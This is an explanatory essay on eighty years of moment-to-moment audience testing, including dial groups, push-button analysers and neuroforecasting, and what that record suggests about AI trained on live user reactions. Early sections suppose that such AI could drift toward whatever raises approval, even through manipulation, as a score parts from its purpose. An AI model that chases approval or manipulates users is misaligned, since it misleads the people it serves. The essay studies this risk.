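# What decades of moment-to-moment audience testing predict about AI optimized on live human reactions

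## How audience testing began and why it resembles some AI training

Moment-to-moment testing means recording an audience's reaction continuously while it watches or listens, instead of asking for an opinion afterwards. Researchers also call it continuous or real-time response measurement. American broadcasters took it up at the end of the 1930s, and advertisers and political consultants followed. All of them used the results to change what audiences would see or hear next. Some AI developers now similarly collect users' ratings, or track how users behave in a conversation, and adjust the system towards whatever drew the better reaction. The record of more than eighty years of audience testing gives some grounds for predicting how AI trained this way will behave.

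In a dial test, the best-known form of the method, each participant turns a dial or moves a slider to show approval or interest. Frontline's *The Persuaders*, a documentary that the American public broadcaster PBS aired in November 2004, shows a session run by Frank Luntz, a pollster who had worked for many prominent Republicans. He was testing language for a Florida electricity company that wanted public support for a change in its environmental regulation. He read out phrases and counted four responses for "21st-century technology" and eleven for "integrity". The participants then used dials running from 0 to 100 as they listened to a speech by a power company executive. When the executive began discussing a change of fuels, Luntz watched the line on the screen and called out that it was climbing.

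In an interview that Frontline published alongside the film, Luntz said he would leave the policy alone and tell the company's Washington representative which words to use in its defence. He would base that advice on a single evening's session, in which the group had warmed to a case built on "common sense" and "accountability".

### From push-buttons to online sliders

The technique began in radio. Frank Stanton, a psychologist, joined the research department of the CBS network in 1935, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Frank Stanton*. He distrusted people's memories of their own listening. As a doctoral student, he had built boxes that logged when a household's radio was on, so that he could compare the log with the family's own account (Schmidt, 2006, *Radio Reception and Theories of Society*). In 1937 Stanton began working with Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian social scientist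 and the new director of the Princeton Radio Research Project, which had a three-year, $67,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Together they developed the Program Analyzer, nicknamed "Little Annie".

Tore Hallonquist and Edward Suchman described the machine in a chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944). Ten listeners each held a green button in one hand and a red one in the other. They pressed green for as long as they liked what they heard, red for as long as they disliked it, and neither when they were indifferent. Each button shifted a pen an eighth of an inch on a moving paper tape that also marked the seconds. Afterwards an interviewer put the tape up on the wall and asked the listeners to explain their presses. The researchers then added up the likes and dislikes for every six seconds of the programme and plotted the totals as a curve. A line like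 this, for one person or a whole group, is called a trace.

The device spread quickly outside the university. Stanton used it at CBS, and Schmidt found in the archives that the advertising agency McCann-Erickson paid a regular royalty for it from 1943. The sociologist Robert Merton directed tests that used it on Frank Capra's wartime propaganda films, and later recalled that the young viewers had not understood what Capra was talking about.

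Television testing followed the same pattern with larger groups. Around 1950, NBC showed recordings of its top programmes in a New York theatre two or three times a week, where up to 80 people turned a knob to "Good", "Fair" or "Poor". Hugh Beville, the network's research director, wrote in *Viewers Rate Television Programs* that he hoped to learn how long a scene could run before liking fell and how a programme could be slanted towards its main market. NBC also tried the method on people at home, who saw small numbers flash on the screen during *Quiz Kids* and marked their reactions on ballots sent by post.

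By the 1960s, the dials were wired into the seats of a theatre called Preview House, where technicians watched the curves from a control room upstairs. The testing company's chairman told Quirk's, in *Trends and developments in moment to moment research*, that almost every ABC and NBC series was tested there between the 1960s and the start of the 1980s. CBS kept using buttons. *Leading Questions*, a Moyers television documentary from the end of the 1980s, shows a CBS test in which 25 tourists in Los Angeles pressed red and green buttons just as Stanton's listeners had.

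Cheap microcomputers then made the equipment portable. The Perception Analyzer came out in 1985, and *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (Mitchell, 2015) traces it directly back to Little Annie. According to *The Tech Behind Political Message Testing*, a history by its maker, Dialsmith, groups ranged from 10 to 500 people and the system read every dial every second. In 2014 the company added an online version with an on-screen slider, which let clients test larger and more scattered groups and run several studies in a short time. These changes made the readings far easier to collect, but researchers still disagree about how reliable and valid they are.

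### The loop

A radio serial of the early 1940s illustrates the whole process. It mixed homely philosophy and rural gossip with old songs and hymns. The researchers combined listeners' button presses into an average attitude score, which was .48 in each of the first two tests. Everybody liked the old songs, but only religious listeners thoroughly enjoyed the hymns, so the researchers advised cutting the hymns back. A later episode with only two hymns scored .66. The producers also gradually made the characters younger, because the emphasis on old people and memories had put off younger listeners. By the end, the programme's standard audience rating had more than doubled, according to Lazarsfeld and Stanton's volume. No unchanged version ran alongside for comparison, so other causes may account for part of that rise. The rating also measured only how many people listened, not how the programme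 affected them.

The process has five steps: record a reaction, score it, select what to keep or change, deliver the result, and change the audience by doing so. The changed audience then supplies the next round of reactions, which makes the process a loop. For example, a serial with younger characters may draw younger listeners, whose button presses then favour even younger characters. This is an example of drift, the gradual movement towards whatever raises the reaction signal (any record of a human response used to judge or train a system). Drift can happen without anyone intending it.

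A chatbot can be developed through the same loop. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or they stay in the conversation or leave it. Software turns those events into numbers, which the developer uses to alter the model or choose between models. The developer then releases the new version to the same public, whose expectations it may shift. A reaction-trained AI is a system whose training or selection depends on such signals. The term excludes much AI training, such as training a model to write code that is scored by automatic tests, because no audience is involved.

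### Diagnosing, choosing and training

Broadcasters first wanted reaction data to find faults. In Columbia University's oral history *Frank Stanton*, Stanton recalled adding the pluses and minuses into one curve; a fall in the curve as the programme went on was the first sign of trouble. One wartime programme opened with more than thirty seconds of a proclamation in German. Listeners began pressing dislike at once, and more than half of the 69 said they would have switched off within those thirty seconds. In interviews, some said they had taken it for a foreign-language broadcast, others for a recording of Hitler. In this case the trace showed only where the problem was, and people worked out the cause and decided what to do about it.

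Choosing between versions takes less understanding, because testers can find a winner without knowing why it won. For Ronald Reagan's 1984 campaign, creative teams brought the pollster Richard Wirthlin about a dozen advertisements meant to calm fears that Reagan would be too ready to use military force. Wirthlin told Moyers that his team picked three, tried them on focus groups and went with one about a bear in the woods. Luntz used split samples, wording a question one way for half the participants and another way for the rest. The online equivalent is the A/B test, in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave.

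In automatic training, no person picks the winner. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to produce any particular reply. During this training, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each one a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts. Asking people to rate every reply would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. Little Annie's interviewers could ask a listener why she had pressed red, but the basic training cycle has no step for asking people the reasons for their reactions.

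### Why a rising score can part from its purpose

Reward is nearly always a proxy, measured because the thing actually wanted is hard to measure. Radio researchers met this problem early, when they adapted the Program Analyzer for classroom teaching. They tried labelling the buttons "understand" and "don't understand", then "interesting" and "uninteresting", then "important" and "unimportant". Schmidt reports that only "I am getting what I want" and its opposite gave consistent results. The buttons therefore recorded whether pupils were satisfied, although a teacher wants to know whether they are learning.

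The researcher John Baggaley encountered the same gap in one of his studies, which he described in a 1987 article that Mitchell quotes. Baggaley had to restrain a television producer from firing a presenter whose appearances drew low ratings, pointing out that a presenter with little visual appeal might still be a good educator. He added that a programme could get high moment-to-moment ratings and still plainly fail at its main objective.

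A gap of this kind does limited harm while the score is only used as information, but it matters more when people are under pressure to raise the score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The general form, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes a worse guide when people start aiming at it.

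Simple arithmetic explains part of the mechanism. Let a version's score be S = V + E, where V is the value its maker wants and E is everything else that moves the score. Suppose V and E are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread. Then, on average, half of any high score is V and half is E. The best-scoring of 10 versions will have an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1, both measured in standard deviations of V. For the best of 1,000, those figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from more versions therefore improves the product, but it also roughly doubles the gap between the winner's score and its true value.

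The results are worse when whatever raises E also reduces V. For example, an editor might adjust a half-hour lesson to please a dial group. A few jokes raise the trace and keep pupils awake, so learning improves. More jokes raise the trace again but take time from the material. Past some point, approval keeps rising while learning falls, and an editor who sees only the trace can't tell when to stop. A producer who runs two or three tests may never reach that point. A training process that makes thousands of small adjustments towards a higher score is much more likely to pass it, unless the developer keeps a separate outcome measure, such as a test of what pupils have learned.

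### Persuasion and manipulation

A score can also rise because a message manipulates its audience, which means influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement or misleading them, instead of by giving them good reasons. The trace could look identical to one produced by ordinary persuasion. For example, an electricity executive might tell a dial group, with accurate figures, that new plants will burn less fuel for the same power. This is ordinary persuasion, even if the executive chose the argument because it had tested well. It would be manipulation if the executive had learned that the word "clean" raises the line and used it to describe a plan that will increase pollution.

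Emotion alone doesn't show whether a message is manipulative, since a true and relevant fact can move people to tears. Luntz told Frontline that his one fixed limit was lying and that he could do almost anything else, including appeal to emotion. That rule would still let him exploit a fear or use true statements to create a false impression.

Luntz's most famous phrase, "death tax", is close to that line. He promoted it as a name for the American estate tax and claimed that it persuaded 75 per cent of the public to support abolishing the tax. He called the name a clarification, because the tax falls due when someone dies. But the tax applied only to large estates, so a voter who took the name to mean that every death was taxed would have been misled. Whether the phrase was manipulative therefore depends on what people came to believe about who paid, and a dial that runs from disagree to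 agree does not record that.

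## What a dial records and how a trace becomes a verdict

The readings from a dial test depend on decisions researchers make beforehand, including whom to invite. Public Opinion Strategies, an American polling firm that has run hundreds of sessions, recruits 30 to 40 people for each and can recruit from whatever group the client wants to reach. Participants turn their dials for 45 minutes to an hour while the client watches through a one-way mirror and sees the results as they come in. The firm then divides the participants into discussion groups of 10 to 15.

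### From the instruction to the average

Participants first need to know what a turn of the dial means. In dial groups that the communication researcher Dan Schill has run for the television network CNN, undecided voters rate their reaction to each point in a speech or debate on a scale from 1 to 100, according to JMU's *Dialed in* (2016), a profile by his university. Baggaley (1987), in *Continual Response Measurement*, describes asking a different question during the 1980 debate between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. He had roughly two dozen viewers in Newfoundland press a button for whichever candidate was winning the most votes at that moment. They had to guess how other people were reacting, so a loyal Carter supporter could press Reagan's button without liking him any better.

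A single curve can mix the answers to several questions, even when listeners are clearly told which one to answer. Hallonquist and Suchman told one group of radio listeners to judge whether they liked each part of a programme, and another group to judge whether it interested them. The two curves came out almost the same. In their chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's volume, they explain that listeners changed their basis of judgement to suit the material, rating music by how much they liked it, news by how much it interested them, and discussions by whether they agreed.

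The readings also depend on the device. A push-button usually registers a reaction only while someone holds it down, whereas a dial stays where the person left it. A dial therefore gives a reading for every moment, even when the person has stopped paying attention. But Maier (2013) warns in *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* that a still dial does not prove that the viewer has stopped reacting. Finer scales can also be too hard to use. When Baggaley gave Newfoundland fishermen four buttons running from "good" to "poor", they mostly used the two extremes. A second group had only those two buttons and used them without difficulty.

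Software reads the devices at fixed intervals. The system behind the "worm", the line that Australian broadcasters show during election debates, checks each dial three times a second, and Baggaley's equipment could register a change every quarter of a second. People react much more slowly. Hallonquist and Suchman played a programme twice and found that the peaks came 6.8 seconds earlier, on average, at the second hearing. Part of the gap arose because listeners already knew what was coming, so the figure is only a rough guide to the delay. But a speaker at 150 words a minute says 17 words in 6.8 seconds, and has often started another sentence by then. The delay was shorter when people felt strongly, so moving the whole trace back by a fixed number of seconds would not fully correct for it.

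The software then averages the readings for each moment. Thirty people who all leave their dials at 50 produce the same average as 15 people at 0 and 15 at 100. Splitting the group can reveal this difference. Baggaley showed an anti-smoking film to 93 adults, and their average approval climbed steadily. When he separated out the 45 smokers, who were the film's target audience, they had been substantially more negative than the others from an early stage. But splitting a commercial session of 30 people in half leaves only 15 in each group, which makes each average less certain.

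The discussion afterwards is supposed to supply the reasons for listeners' reactions. Hallonquist and Suchman advised interviewers to keep the paper tape in view, because some listeners denied having pressed the red button when they found themselves in a minority. If listeners couldn't remember why they had reacted, the interviewer replayed that part of the programme. Asking them how to improve the programme was seldom useful, since most had never thought about how to put a broadcast together.

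### Would another group give the same trace?

A measuring tool is reliable if repeating the test gives a similar result, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Schill and his colleague Rita Kirk, who had persuaded CNN to use dials in its debate coverage, argued in 2009 that a large body of research had shown the method to be both. They said the idea that it was inherently unsound should be "put to rest", and accused critics of mistaking a dial group for an opinion poll, which needs a random sample of the public.

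Mitchell checked some of the studies they cited and found more doubt than they had suggested. Horace Schwerin, an advertising executive who clearly wanted the Program Analyzer to succeed, wrote in 1940 that his results were encouraging but that his sample was too small for any of them to be conclusive. He added that programmes made up of similar items would need larger groups. Baggaley, another of their sources, had written that the validity and reliability of such data were "open to question".

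The early figures fit Schwerin's caution. Hallonquist and Suchman played a variety programme to two groups of 40, and the groups' rankings of its parts had a correlation of .91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For a drama, with two groups of 35, the correlation was .74. The acts in a variety show differ more than the scenes of a play, which probably makes them easier to rank. Hallonquist and Suchman concluded that fairly small groups could identify the popular sections of a programme but could not determine the appeal of small items within a section.

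Later German studies of election debates point the same way. *Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement* (Maier, Maurer and colleagues, 2007) compared two studies of the second televised debate of the 2002 federal election. One audience used dials and the other used push-buttons. Maier reports that the two traces correlated at 0.39 overall and at up to 0.69 in key passages, and regards this as evidence that both devices are reliable. That is a generous reading, because at a correlation of 0.39 either trace accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the other. The audiences also differed, so some of the disagreement may not be measurement error.

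Other comparisons have produced higher figures. *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen* (Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues, 2021) cites a correlation of 0.77 between physical dials and on-screen sliders when researchers randomly assigned people to devices. It also cites coefficients above 0.51 from a test in which one group watched in a laboratory and another at home. That design matches *Breaking Out of the Lab*, which compared laboratory viewers of the 2013 German debate with viewers who used a smartphone app.

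Waldvogel and colleagues then ran a stricter check on their own data. Between 173 and 269 people had rated each of three state election debates in 2017, using buttons on a web page. The researchers repeatedly split each audience at random into halves and compared the two average traces. The halves agreed only moderately, and in some cases weakly. These viewers were at home, where they could easily be distracted, so traces from a supervised dial group of the same size might agree better. But commercial groups are much smaller, and average traces from small groups agree less with each other.

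Each viewer's ratings, by contrast, were highly consistent from one part of a debate to the next. Party loyalty probably explains much of that consistency. A statistical model using only the live ratings could separate supporters of the two main parties with 79 to 89 per cent accuracy. The ratings therefore recorded something real, but much of it was opinion that viewers already held before the debate.

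Editors act on small details in a trace. In Dialsmith's *Entertainment Research*, the media researcher Aaron Paquette describes using second-by-second results to remove whole scenes, reorder material and quicken the pace. The evidence supports using a trace to find the weak third of a programme, but gives much less support for cutting one line because the curve dipped.

### What the numbers agree with

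The main evidence that live ratings are valid comes from comparing them with later opinions. After allowing for party loyalty, Waldvogel and colleagues found that live ratings strongly predicted how well viewers thought each candidate had done, with standardised coefficients of 0.79 to 0.89. A coefficient of 1 would mean that viewers whose live ratings were one standard deviation higher gave verdicts one standard deviation higher. Hallonquist and Suchman had found a similar pattern on their scale from −3.19 to +3.19. Listeners who afterwards said they were very interested averaged 1.28, and bored listeners averaged −0.07.

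Such results show that people's dial ratings largely agree with their questionnaire answers. They do not show whether anyone learned anything or changed their vote, because both measures record the same person's approval within a short time. Hallonquist and Suchman also proposed testing validity by revising a weak passage and checking whether its score rose. When producers replaced the wartime programme's German-language opening with an English one, the score rose from −.40 to +.57, and a shorter opening with a musical theme raised it to +.95. These gains were good evidence that the changes pleased listeners, but it would be circular to use them as proof that the instrument measures quality, since the same instrument both identified the weak passage and scored the revisions.

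Live ratings can still correct expert guesswork. In a 2005 election debate, the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder declared his love for his wife, and commentators assumed this had made a strong impression. Maier recounts that the ratings showed no particular effect on viewers.

### Baggaley's list of faults

Baggaley used the method for years and thought it valuable, which gives his criticisms some weight. His first was that ratings are subject to sequence effects. Viewers rate a weak moment higher in a good programme than they would on its own, and they rate a decent moment lower after a bad run. He cited a 1987 study by Fenwick and Rice in which advertisements almost always scored higher at the start of a test than later. Hallonquist and Suchman had seen the same carry-over in a variety show with ten breaks for applause, where how much people liked the applause had a correlation of .75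 with how much they had liked the act before it.

Dials add their own error because people who can stop anywhere on a scale tend to turn too far or not far enough. Baggaley therefore preferred labelled buttons. Even with buttons, he noted, a press on "fairly good" might express a considered judgement or relief that a very poor scene had ended, and averaging across a group hides the difference.

The hardest problem is interpreting a peak or a dip. Baggaley nearly misread one in his own research. He and a colleague showed 19 high-school students a film about the Canadian seal hunt. When a hunter killed a seal, the number of students pressing "good" fell by half. The researchers first attributed this to squeamishness, because it looked like disgust at the killing and the girls reacted most strongly. But the dip came largely from four girls whose fathers hunted seals. They were used to the killing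 and approved of it, but they feared that the public would see their fathers as barbarous. The researchers confirmed this with the students the next morning. A producer who had only the trace would have concluded almost the opposite, that the killing itself disgusted the girls. Four people are too few to support any general claim about hunting families, but the case shows that an obvious explanation of a dip can be badly wrong.

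A writer may even want a negative reaction. Hallonquist and Suchman pointed out that listeners to a melodrama might press the red button at a villain without wanting to turn the programme off. The more they disliked him, the more they might enjoy his defeat.

### Turning a trace into one judgement

Reading the dials once a second during a half-hour programme yields 1,800 averages, which someone must then turn into a judgement of whether the programme did well. After the first presidential debate of 2012, the CNN journalist Erin Burnett did this by counting peaks. Mitchell records that she told viewers Mitt Romney had produced seven of the highest-scoring moments and Barack Obama about four, based on the responses of 39 undecided voters. A count of peaks ignores everything between them, including any long stretches that people disliked.

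The usual alternative is the mean of all the readings. Maier doubts that it matches how people judge, because it gives every second equal weight. In debate studies, the mean was strongly but imperfectly related to viewers' choice of winner, which suggested to him that viewers gave some passages more weight than others.

In the 1990s the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman offered a different account, now known as the peak-end rule. They found that people's memory of a short film or other brief experience depended heavily on its most intense moment and its last, and very little on its length. Hallonquist and Suchman had noticed something similar in radio listeners, who focused on the end of a programme when answering questions afterwards.

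A more flexible approach is to estimate the weight of each moment from data. Let x(t) be the trace, with time t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let w(t) be the weight of each moment. Then:

overall rating = ∫ w(t)x(t)dt

The integral multiplies each reading by its weight and adds up the results. *Interpreting scalar-on-function regression* and *Tutorial on Bayesian Functional Regression Using Stan* (2025) also include a constant for the starting level. If w(t) equals 1 throughout, the formula gives the simple mean. The formula can give extra weight to the end, but it can't reproduce the whole peak-end rule, because the peak falls in a different place in each trace.

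The choice of method can reverse a result. Suppose two advertisements get the following average ratings in each quarter of their running time. The weighted score assumes weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for the four quarters.

| Advertisement | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Simple mean | Average of peak and end | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
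| B | 40 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 57.5 | 75 | 63 |

Advertisement A wins on the simple mean but loses on both other measures. In the weighted score, raising the last quarter by ten points adds five points, but the same improvement in the first quarter adds only one. An editor who follows that score will therefore spend most of the effort on the ending, even if the opening has something to explain.

To estimate the real weights, researchers look for those that best predict each person's overall rating from their trace. With only thirty people and 1,800 readings from each, countless sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly. Statisticians therefore add assumptions, for example that the weight changes smoothly over time. In a Bayesian model, they specify in advance which patterns of weights are more plausible, then use the data to revise those judgments. Sam Hui, Tom Meyvis and Henry Assael applied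 this approach to tests of television pilots in *Analyzing Moment-to-Moment Data Using a Bayesian Functional Linear Model*.

A large weight doesn't prove that a moment caused the verdict. A dial stays where the participant leaves it, so a good joke in the third minute may keep the readings high in the fourth and fifth. The model may then attribute the joke's effect to those later minutes.

### The best of twenty

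Even with a sensible scoring method, luck can decide the winner. Suppose an agency makes twenty equally good versions of an advertisement, each of which would average 55 out of 100 if the entire target audience rated it. The agency shows each version to a separate group of 30 people. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, so the average for a group has a standard error of 20/√30, or about 3.65 points.

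With twenty groups, the highest average will typically be about 1.87 standard errors above the true score, so the highest-scoring version would get about 62 and the lowest about 48. The chance that at least one version reaches 60 is roughly 83 per cent. If an analyst compared only the top and bottom versions, the difference would usually be statistically significant on a standard test, because the test doesn't account for the analyst having picked the extremes from twenty versions.

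The simplest remedy is to show the winner to a new group, where its expected score is 55 again. The agency could instead show all twenty versions to the same 30 people, so that no version benefits from a friendlier group, but then the viewing order would affect the scores.

Larger groups help more. With 30,000 people per version, the best of twenty equally good versions would score only about 55.2. A company that tests a chatbot on thousands of people is therefore less likely to be misled by this kind of luck than a pollster with 30 dials. But a large sample doesn't correct for a misleading question or a delayed reaction, since those errors push everyone's answers in the same direction.

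### Does constant rating change how people listen?

The philosopher Theodor Adorno, who studied music broadcasts at the Princeton Radio Research Project from 1938 to 1941, thought such research was basically about how to manipulate the masses. In a passage that Mitchell applies to the Program Analyzer, Adorno compared this way of treating music to a ready-made pancake mix. The listener stops thinking and merely judges the taste, as though the music that tasted best must also be the best music. On this view, asking people for a stream of instant verdicts encourages shallower listening. Mitchell similarly complains that traces shown on screen during debates teach viewers to judge an argument almost as soon as they hear it.

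Hallonquist and Suchman argued that stopping a programme to ask questions would ruin the experience, and that waiting until the end would lose most of the detail. Pressing a button, they said, left people listening much as they did at home. Schill and Kirk went further, defending on-screen traces as democratic and good for citizens' engagement.

Maier tested part of the question by showing students excerpts from a 2009 German state election debate. Some rated the candidates with dials, some rated them with buttons, and the rest only watched. Those with devices mostly disagreed that operating them had been distracting, with averages between −0.8 and −1.5 on a scale from −2 to +2. Their memory was unaffected when the candidates spoke calmly in turn, but when the candidates argued fiercely, students using either device remembered less than those who only watched.

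Rating therefore took people's attention away from difficult material without their noticing, which supports a narrow version of Adorno's objection. His larger claim was about what happens to people who get used to listening this way, and excerpts of about six minutes are much too short to test it.

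## What brain, face and body measurements add

In Maier's experiment, students who used a dial or buttons during heated exchanges remembered less of those exchanges. Neuromarketing, the use of brain, face, eye or skin measurements to judge advertising, products or political messages, largely avoids this problem because participants only have to watch. Its promoters also claim that these measurements reflect people's reactions more truthfully than their own answers do. Boksem and Smidts's *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (2015) sets a useful test for that claim, which is whether adding neural measures significantly improves predictions based on conventional measures.

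### What each instrument detects

Active brain cells use oxygen, and nearby blood vessels deliver more. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks this change, because oxygen changes blood's magnetic properties. The scanner can locate activity to within about a millimetre, even deep inside the brain, but blood flow responds slowly. Researchers therefore shift the readings by four to six seconds, not much less than the delay Hallonquist and Suchman estimated for radio listeners' buttons. Because of this delay, a scan is little better than a dial at identifying the exact line that caused a reaction.

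Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It can track rapid changes in brain activity, but it locates them only roughly and picks up mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues, 2015) compared all the main instruments except facial coding. Its EEG analysis focused on alpha waves, which repeat 8 to 12 times a second. These waves weaken when the underlying brain area becomes more active, so weak alpha waves at the back of the head suggest that the viewer is processing more of the picture.

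The other instruments are cheaper and do not measure the brain at all.

| Instrument | What it detects | Speed | What analysts infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | 2–5 seconds | Emotion, memory or desire, depending on the region |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Attention, attraction or withdrawal |
| Facial coding | Facial movements on video | Each video frame | Emotions such as joy or disgust |
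| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest and for how long | 60–120 readings a second | Attention |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | A short delay | Strength of arousal |

Eye trackers can also measure the pupil, which widens when people are aroused. But it widens in dim light too, and Venkatraman and colleagues left pupil size out of their analysis because the advertisements varied in brightness.

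### From a signal to a feeling

Skin conductance shows how strongly someone is reacting, but a delighted viewer and a disgusted one can produce the same reading. EEG analysts try to separate the two by comparing activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Some psychologists interpret greater activity on the left as pleasure. Others think it reflects an urge to approach something, whether or not the feeling is pleasant.

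Brain regions are no easier to interpret, because each has several functions. Venkatraman and colleagues used the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, as a measure of both attention and desire for the product. The amygdala often responds more to unpleasant things than to pleasant ones, yet it was also more active during the advertisements people liked. Studies of patients with amygdala damage suggest it may respond mainly to the strength of an emotion.

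Inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference, and it can be wrong most of the time. Suppose viewers want a product in 100 out of 1,000 moments, and a region is active in 80 per cent of those moments and 30 per cent of the others. The region will be active in 80 moments when viewers want the product and 270 when they don't. An analyst who reads activity as desire will be right in only 80 of 350 cases, or 23 per cent. The inference is more reliable if the region rarely responds to anything else, or if viewers want the product more often.

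Facial coding has the same weakness. *The Body Knows*, an article on the trade site New Neuromarketing, describes software that sorts expressions into joy, anger, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust and contempt. But people also smile out of politeness and frown when they concentrate, and many feel strongly without moving their faces. Software can therefore detect a smile perfectly and still be wrong to label it joy. Baggaley learned only by asking his students that their reaction was the opposite of what he had first assumed.

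Some marketing studies infer from a brain signal that an advertisement will work. *Is EEG Suitable for Marketing Research*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues on public health and social cause campaigns. Alpha waves over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, weakened during only one advertisement, and the researchers took this to suggest that it would be the most effective. That conclusion needs separate evidence that this pattern predicts what people do.

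### Forecasting a crowd from thirty people

A signal can predict behaviour even if nobody knows which feeling it reflects. Neuroforecasting uses brain activity in a small group to predict what a much larger one will do. Berkman, Lieberman and Falk (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, tested this on three television campaigns for an American quit-smoking phone line. They scanned 31 heavy smokers who wanted to quit, according to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*, and also asked them which campaign would work best. Calls in the month after each launch were 2.8 to 32 times the previous month's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Small "Neural Focus Groups" Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success* reports that ranking the campaigns by activity in the smokers' medial prefrontal cortex gave the correct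 order, while the smokers' own ranking was exactly the reverse.

That result made neuroforecasting look far better than a questionnaire, but it rests on three campaigns, and a random ranking of three would be correct one time in six. Later studies of the same kind of message favoured brain data less clearly. In *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, Falk and her colleagues predicted the response to 400,000 emails. Brain activity improved on predictions from smokers' own ratings, and the two together explained up to 65 per cent of the variation. The brain data helped with strong negative images about smoking but not with neutral ones. In another email campaign, the images that smokers said made them want to quit were also the ones that drew clicks, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Brain Imaging Predicts Response to Public Health Campaign* (2019).

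Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, recorded viewers' EEG and calculated how closely their signals rose and fell together. This measure, called inter-subject correlation, captures how similar the brain responses are, not how strong. The signals should be more similar when a scene holds everyone's attention than when their minds wander. Among 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*, this similarity explained 16 per cent of the variation in how often the original audience had tweeted during each scene and 36 per cent of the minute-by-minute variation in audience size. Tweets can be hostile, so the measure may track interest more than liking.

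The same researchers then showed 12 volunteers 20 Super Bowl advertisements that the public had rated in an online survey. Similarity explained 66 per cent of the variation in the public's ratings and the volunteers' own ratings explained 59 per cent, a small gap for 20 advertisements. When the team repeated the analysis with fMRI on 14 other people, the relationship was not statistically significant.

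Venkatraman and colleagues used a more objective outcome, sales, to test 37 television advertisements on 277 people, divided between questionnaires, eye tracking and body measurements, fMRI, and EEG. For 26 of the advertisements, they could obtain or estimate the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1 per cent change in advertising. Questionnaires predicted it far better than any other method alone. When the other methods were added to the questionnaires, fMRI explained the most additional variation, and the best single predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain structure involved in reward. But 26 advertisements are few for comparing 17 measures, and some of the sales estimates were very uncertain.

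Brian Knutson's group at Stanford focuses on the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (2020), Tong, Acikalin and colleagues analysed brain scans of 36 people watching 32 YouTube videos, focusing on the first four seconds of each. Videos got more daily views when activity was higher in the nucleus accumbens and lower in the anterior insula, which responds to anxiety among other things. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025), Genevsky, Tong and Knutson reused those scans and an earlier set on film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to try to predict the choices of new online samples of 992 and 2,956 people.

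The table shows how much of the variation in each outcome the different measures explained. "Stated or chosen" means participants' ratings in the first row and their choices or viewing behaviour in the others.

| Study | Outcome | Stated or chosen | Brain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmochowski and colleagues | Public ratings of advertisements | 59% | 66% | – |
| Tong and colleagues | Daily YouTube views | 0% | 28% | 23% |
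| Tong and colleagues | Share of each video watched | 35% | 16% | 51% |
| Genevsky and colleagues | Online choices of film projects | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Genevsky and colleagues | Online choices of videos | 1% | 22% | 23% |

Tong's figures include a penalty for each extra predictor, so adding ratings and choices to the brain data could lower the result for daily views. The combined models also included participants' ratings. For viewing time, the apparent gain from brain data, from 35 to 51 per cent, may not carry over to new videos. When the researchers tested their models on videos left out of the fitting, the combined model's typical error was 0.097, the same as for viewing behaviour alone.

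Genevsky and colleagues explain why a brain might forecast better than a choice. They write the value that person i places on option o as

U_io = V_ao + V_io

where V_ao is the part that people share and V_io is personal. They think that quick emotional responses in the nucleus accumbens reflect mostly the shared part, while personal considerations enter later and influence the final choice. If so, a sample of young Californians could forecast what older people elsewhere will like, even when its members would choose differently.

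The crowdfunding results fit that account. Laboratory choices explained 19 per cent of the variation among the quarter of online participants most similar to the scanned group, but 8 per cent among the least similar quarter. Brain activity explained 21 and 23 per cent in the same two groups. Scanning about 20 to 25 people was enough for a statistically significant forecast.

The comparison overstates the advantage of scanning, because the behavioural forecasts came from the same 30 or so people. A company could question thousands of people online for much less money, and could match them to its customers. But the online samples also predicted the real markets poorly. Their preferences had correlations of only 0.12 with the original crowdfunding results and 0.24 with the original video results, and neither was statistically significant.

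The brain region that predicts outcomes also varies between studies. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex forecast calls to the quitline but not YouTube views or film funding. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that different parts of a decision may matter in different markets, such as enjoyment for videos and personal relevance for health advice. That is plausible, but it is also an easy explanation to come up with after seeing the results. To test it convincingly, researchers would need to name the region in advance for a new type of product, scan people before its launch and then wait for the sales figures. Tong and colleagues collected their YouTube figures before the scans, so the views they "forecast" had already happened.

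### Selling hidden desires

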